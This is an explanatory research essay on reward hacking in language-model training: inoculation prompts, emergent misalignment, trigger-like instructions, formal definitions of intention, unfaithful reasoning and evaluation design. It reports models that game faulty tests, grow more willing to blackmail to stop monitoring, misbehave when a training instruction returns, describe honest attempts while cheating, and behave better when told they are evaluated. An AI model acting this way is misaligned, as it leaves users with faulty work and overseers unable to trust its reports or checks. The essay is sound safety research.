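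Both experiments show that a model can learn different things from the same behaviour, depending on the accompanying instructions. When Azarbal and colleagues removed an encouragement to cheat, the model cheated more. MacDiarmid and colleagues added a permission, and their model misbehaved less in other ways. Azarbal's group reversed its first experiment in later work, which Dubiński and colleagues summarise. The group collected answers under instructions that discouraged misbehaviour, then trained the model on those answers with instructions that permitted it. The model learned to resist misbehaving even when it had permission.

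Other researchers have had mixed success with permission:

- Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on coding problems with wrong tests. Without permission, models that learned to cheat became more willing to do things like blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system. With permission, they scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.
- Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's results with openly available models. The models learned to cheat reliably, but the wider misconduct was inconsistent. When they tried six instructions on a small model, the worst misconduct on two tests came from models trained with inoculation prompts.
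- *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes two Qwen models that cheated nearly 100% of the time during training, when their instructions included a hint about the loophole. Without the hint, they almost stopped cheating.

One possible reason for the disagreement is that permission works by breaking a link between cheating and bad character that models learn in pretraining. Golechha and colleagues suggest that smaller open models may associate cheating with wrongdoing less strongly than Claude does. If so, permission would have less of a link to break.

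Dubiński and colleagues found a more worrying limitation. They trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to give obviously incorrect answers. The trained model behaved well under ordinary instructions, but when they restored the exact training instruction, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, for example harmful advice. The figure was 21.6% when another model had generated the false answers used in training. In another experiment, they trained a model on a few dozen answers that matched Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Telling the trained model never to adopt unexpected characters sometimes made it claim to be Hitler.

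They didn't use Anthropic's kind of training, in which a model earns rewards for its own attempts. They also found that the problem shrank when a model learned from its own answers or from examples that included reasoning, and Anthropic's training has both features. So the risk for Claude is probably smaller than these figures suggest, but testing a model only with ordinary questions wouldn't show whether it is.

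### How far the parallel with human intent goes

Suppose a woman breaks into an office and copies some files. She may be a burglar, or the company may have hired her to test its security. Her actions and their results could be the same in both cases, but permission changes what she believed she was doing. Cushman found that judgments of wrongness depend mainly on what the person believed. Permission also changes what we can infer about her. A burglar might well steal from a friend, but we have no reason to expect that of a security tester.

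Similarly, a model that learns in training to cheat against its instructions may generalise to the sort of character who would do that, and who also sabotages and lies. If the instructions allow cheating, a model that cheats is just following them, so it may not generalise in this way.

The parallel does not hold for belief. If the woman believed she had permission, it would hardly matter whether she learned this from a letter that night or from a conversation a year earlier. Jose and Stastny tested this with a model. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards it described reward hacking favourably, defended this view in debates and approved more of its own cheating, and they then trained it to cheat.

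On a combined misconduct score, the runs with this model ranged from 0.37 to 0.55. Models that had neither the documents nor any permission scored 0.25 to 0.36. Teaching the belief in advance seems to have made things worse, while a sentence of permission during training worked. (The documents had already raised misconduct slightly on the test about the monitoring system, but the difference remained when Jose and Stastny left that test out.)

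Jose and Stastny think the documents changed what the model expressed without overriding the older link between cheating and misconduct. They were able to create a new link in the same way. A model trained on about 19,000 documents in which reward hackers judge right and wrong by consequences gave more consequence-based answers to ethical questions after it learned to cheat. Their study covers one model and one set of tasks, and more or better documents might have overridden the older link.

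The two cases also differ because permission affects how observers judge the security tester, whereas it affects what the model itself becomes. A developer can find the method useful without deciding whether a model that cheats has done anything wrong, or whether it has intentions at all.

### What would count as an intention

People attribute intentions to machines more readily when the machines seem able to plan, but that doesn't explain what a machine's intention would be. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention without requiring consciousness or feelings. It assumes that an agent chooses whatever has the highest expected utility, which is the average value the agent places on the possible results, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is.

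Their test is to ask what the agent would do if it could have a result for free. Suppose it chooses action *a*, which affects some outcome *O*. It intended to affect *O* if, for some alternative *b*,

EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*b*, with *O* as *a* would have made it)

EU stands for expected utility. In other words, once the outcome is guaranteed, the agent no longer has a reason to prefer *a*. (The full definition can hold several outcomes fixed together, for agents that act for more than one reason.)

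Suppose two coding models each write a special case to pass a faulty test, which leaves the user with a faulty program. The first model assigns a value of 10 to passing the test and 0 to the program being faulty, and the second assigns the reverse. Both assign −1 to the extra work of writing the special case.

| | Cheat | Be honest | Be honest, but the test passes anyway | Be honest, but the program is faulty anyway |
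|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 9 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Second model | 9 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Both models cheat, because 9 is more than 0, but their intentions differ. The first would be honest if the test were going to pass anyway, so it intended to pass the test, and the faulty program was a side effect. The second would be honest only if the program were going to be faulty anyway, so it intended to harm the user.

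Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define a degree of blameworthiness between 0 and 1. It depends on how much the action raised the probability of a bad outcome compared with an alternative, and is lower if the alternative would have been burdensome. If cheating gives the user a faulty program 90% of the time and honesty does so 10% of the time, the degree is 0.8 before any reduction. The definition uses probabilities from before the act, so luck in the result doesn't change the degree.

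On this definition, the honest traces in Azarbal's experiment contain no intention to cheat, because the definition applies to what an agent does, and the model considered a special case but didn't write one. Training instead strengthened a habit of thinking about cheating. People would hardly blame a student who thought about copying a neighbour's answers and decided against it, but a teacher might not want the rest of the class to practise thinking that way.

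But nobody can look up a language model's utilities. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) develops a similar definition and uses it to infer intentions from behaviour. A researcher could tell the coding model that the test will count as passed whatever the program does. If the model then stops cheating, it was probably trying to pass. If it carries on, it may have had another aim, or it may not have believed the researcher. It may also just be repeating a trick it learned in training, in which case it is wrong to assume that it maximises anything.

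### Whether the reasoning reports the cause

Reading the model's reasons is easier than inferring them, but it only works if the written reasons are accurate. Golechha and colleagues found that these can be misleading. In some training runs, the researchers added a penalty for drifting too far from the model's original behaviour. With a higher penalty, a small Olmo model cheated about as often, but its reasoning more often described an honest attempt to solve the problem, even though its instructions said that the reasoning had to match the answer.

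There were only three cheats, and Golechha and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised them and so didn't need to reason about them. They compared only a few runs and don't claim to have shown that the penalty was the cause. They also saw less misconduct beyond the cheating in the runs with less candid reasoning, though they point out that misconduct is harder to detect when a model doesn't write down its aims.

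Suspect reasoning can also lead to an honest program. In one of Azarbal's examples, the model had to write a program to find the largest of three numbers, and a test wrongly expected 10 when the largest was 30. The model's reasoning ended with a plan to return the first number in certain cases, but the program it wrote always returned the largest. An evaluator who read only the reasoning would have wrongly labelled the program as cheating.

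Reasoning that looks accurate can still be hard to interpret. A model that writes "I should make sure this passes" may be aiming for the reward, or it may be using a programmer's ordinary phrase for getting the code right. A model's general statements about itself are no more reliable. Jose and Stastny's model approved of reward hacking as harmless, then became more misaligned when it learned to do it.

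Written reasoning can still be useful. A model writes its reasoning before its answer and bases the answer partly on it, so the reasoning can influence what the model does even when it is a poor account of why the model does it. That would also explain how suspect reasoning could lead to cheating in Azarbal's experiment.

### What evaluators could label

An evaluator who wants an honest coding model has at least four things to judge.

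| What to judge | Advantage | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| The result | It is cheap, and a program can often check it. | It approves honest answers whose reasoning encourages cheating later. |
| Each step | It shows where the model went wrong, such as the line with the special case. | Models with different aims can take the same steps. |
| The stated reasons | They can reveal an aim that hasn't yet affected the answer. | A model can cheat while describing an honest attempt. |
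| Behaviour across varied situations | It can separate aims that lead to the same behaviour in any one situation. | A model may misbehave only in situations that nobody tests. |

Judging Azarbal's examples by their stated reasons looks like the obvious improvement. One reader proposed removing every trace that stated an intention to pass the tests. The researchers expected that choosing traces that don't mention tests would help. They predicted that if this halved the number of mentions, the effect would shrink by 40% in GPT-4o mini and by 70% in the other models.

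But a rule against mentioning tests would also remove the traces in which the model noticed that a test was wrong. A user would want to know about a wrong test, and a model that never mentions one is less useful and perhaps less honest. To keep those traces, the evaluator would have to distinguish "this test is wrong, so I'll ignore it" from "this test is wrong, so I'll work around it", which takes longer than checking for a word. Rewarding the first phrase could also teach a model to write it before cheating.

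Varying the situation is a better check on this, because a model has to change what it does, not just how it describes it. An evaluator could give the model the same problem with a correct test, with a wrong test, and with a wrong test that doesn't count towards the score. A model whose goal is to help the user should write the same program each time, while one whose goal is to pass should add a special case only for the wrong test that counts.

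The model may also behave differently if it realises that the situations are a test. When Golechha and colleagues told one of their more misaligned models that it was in an evaluation, its misconduct fell by more than when they told it to act ethically. The differences were small, and they tried this on only two models. Evaluators may also not know which instructions to test. In Dubiński and colleagues' study, an evaluator who didn't know about the instruction on unexpected characters would have had little reason to try its opposite. Developers can at least record the instructions they used in training and include variations of them in their tests.
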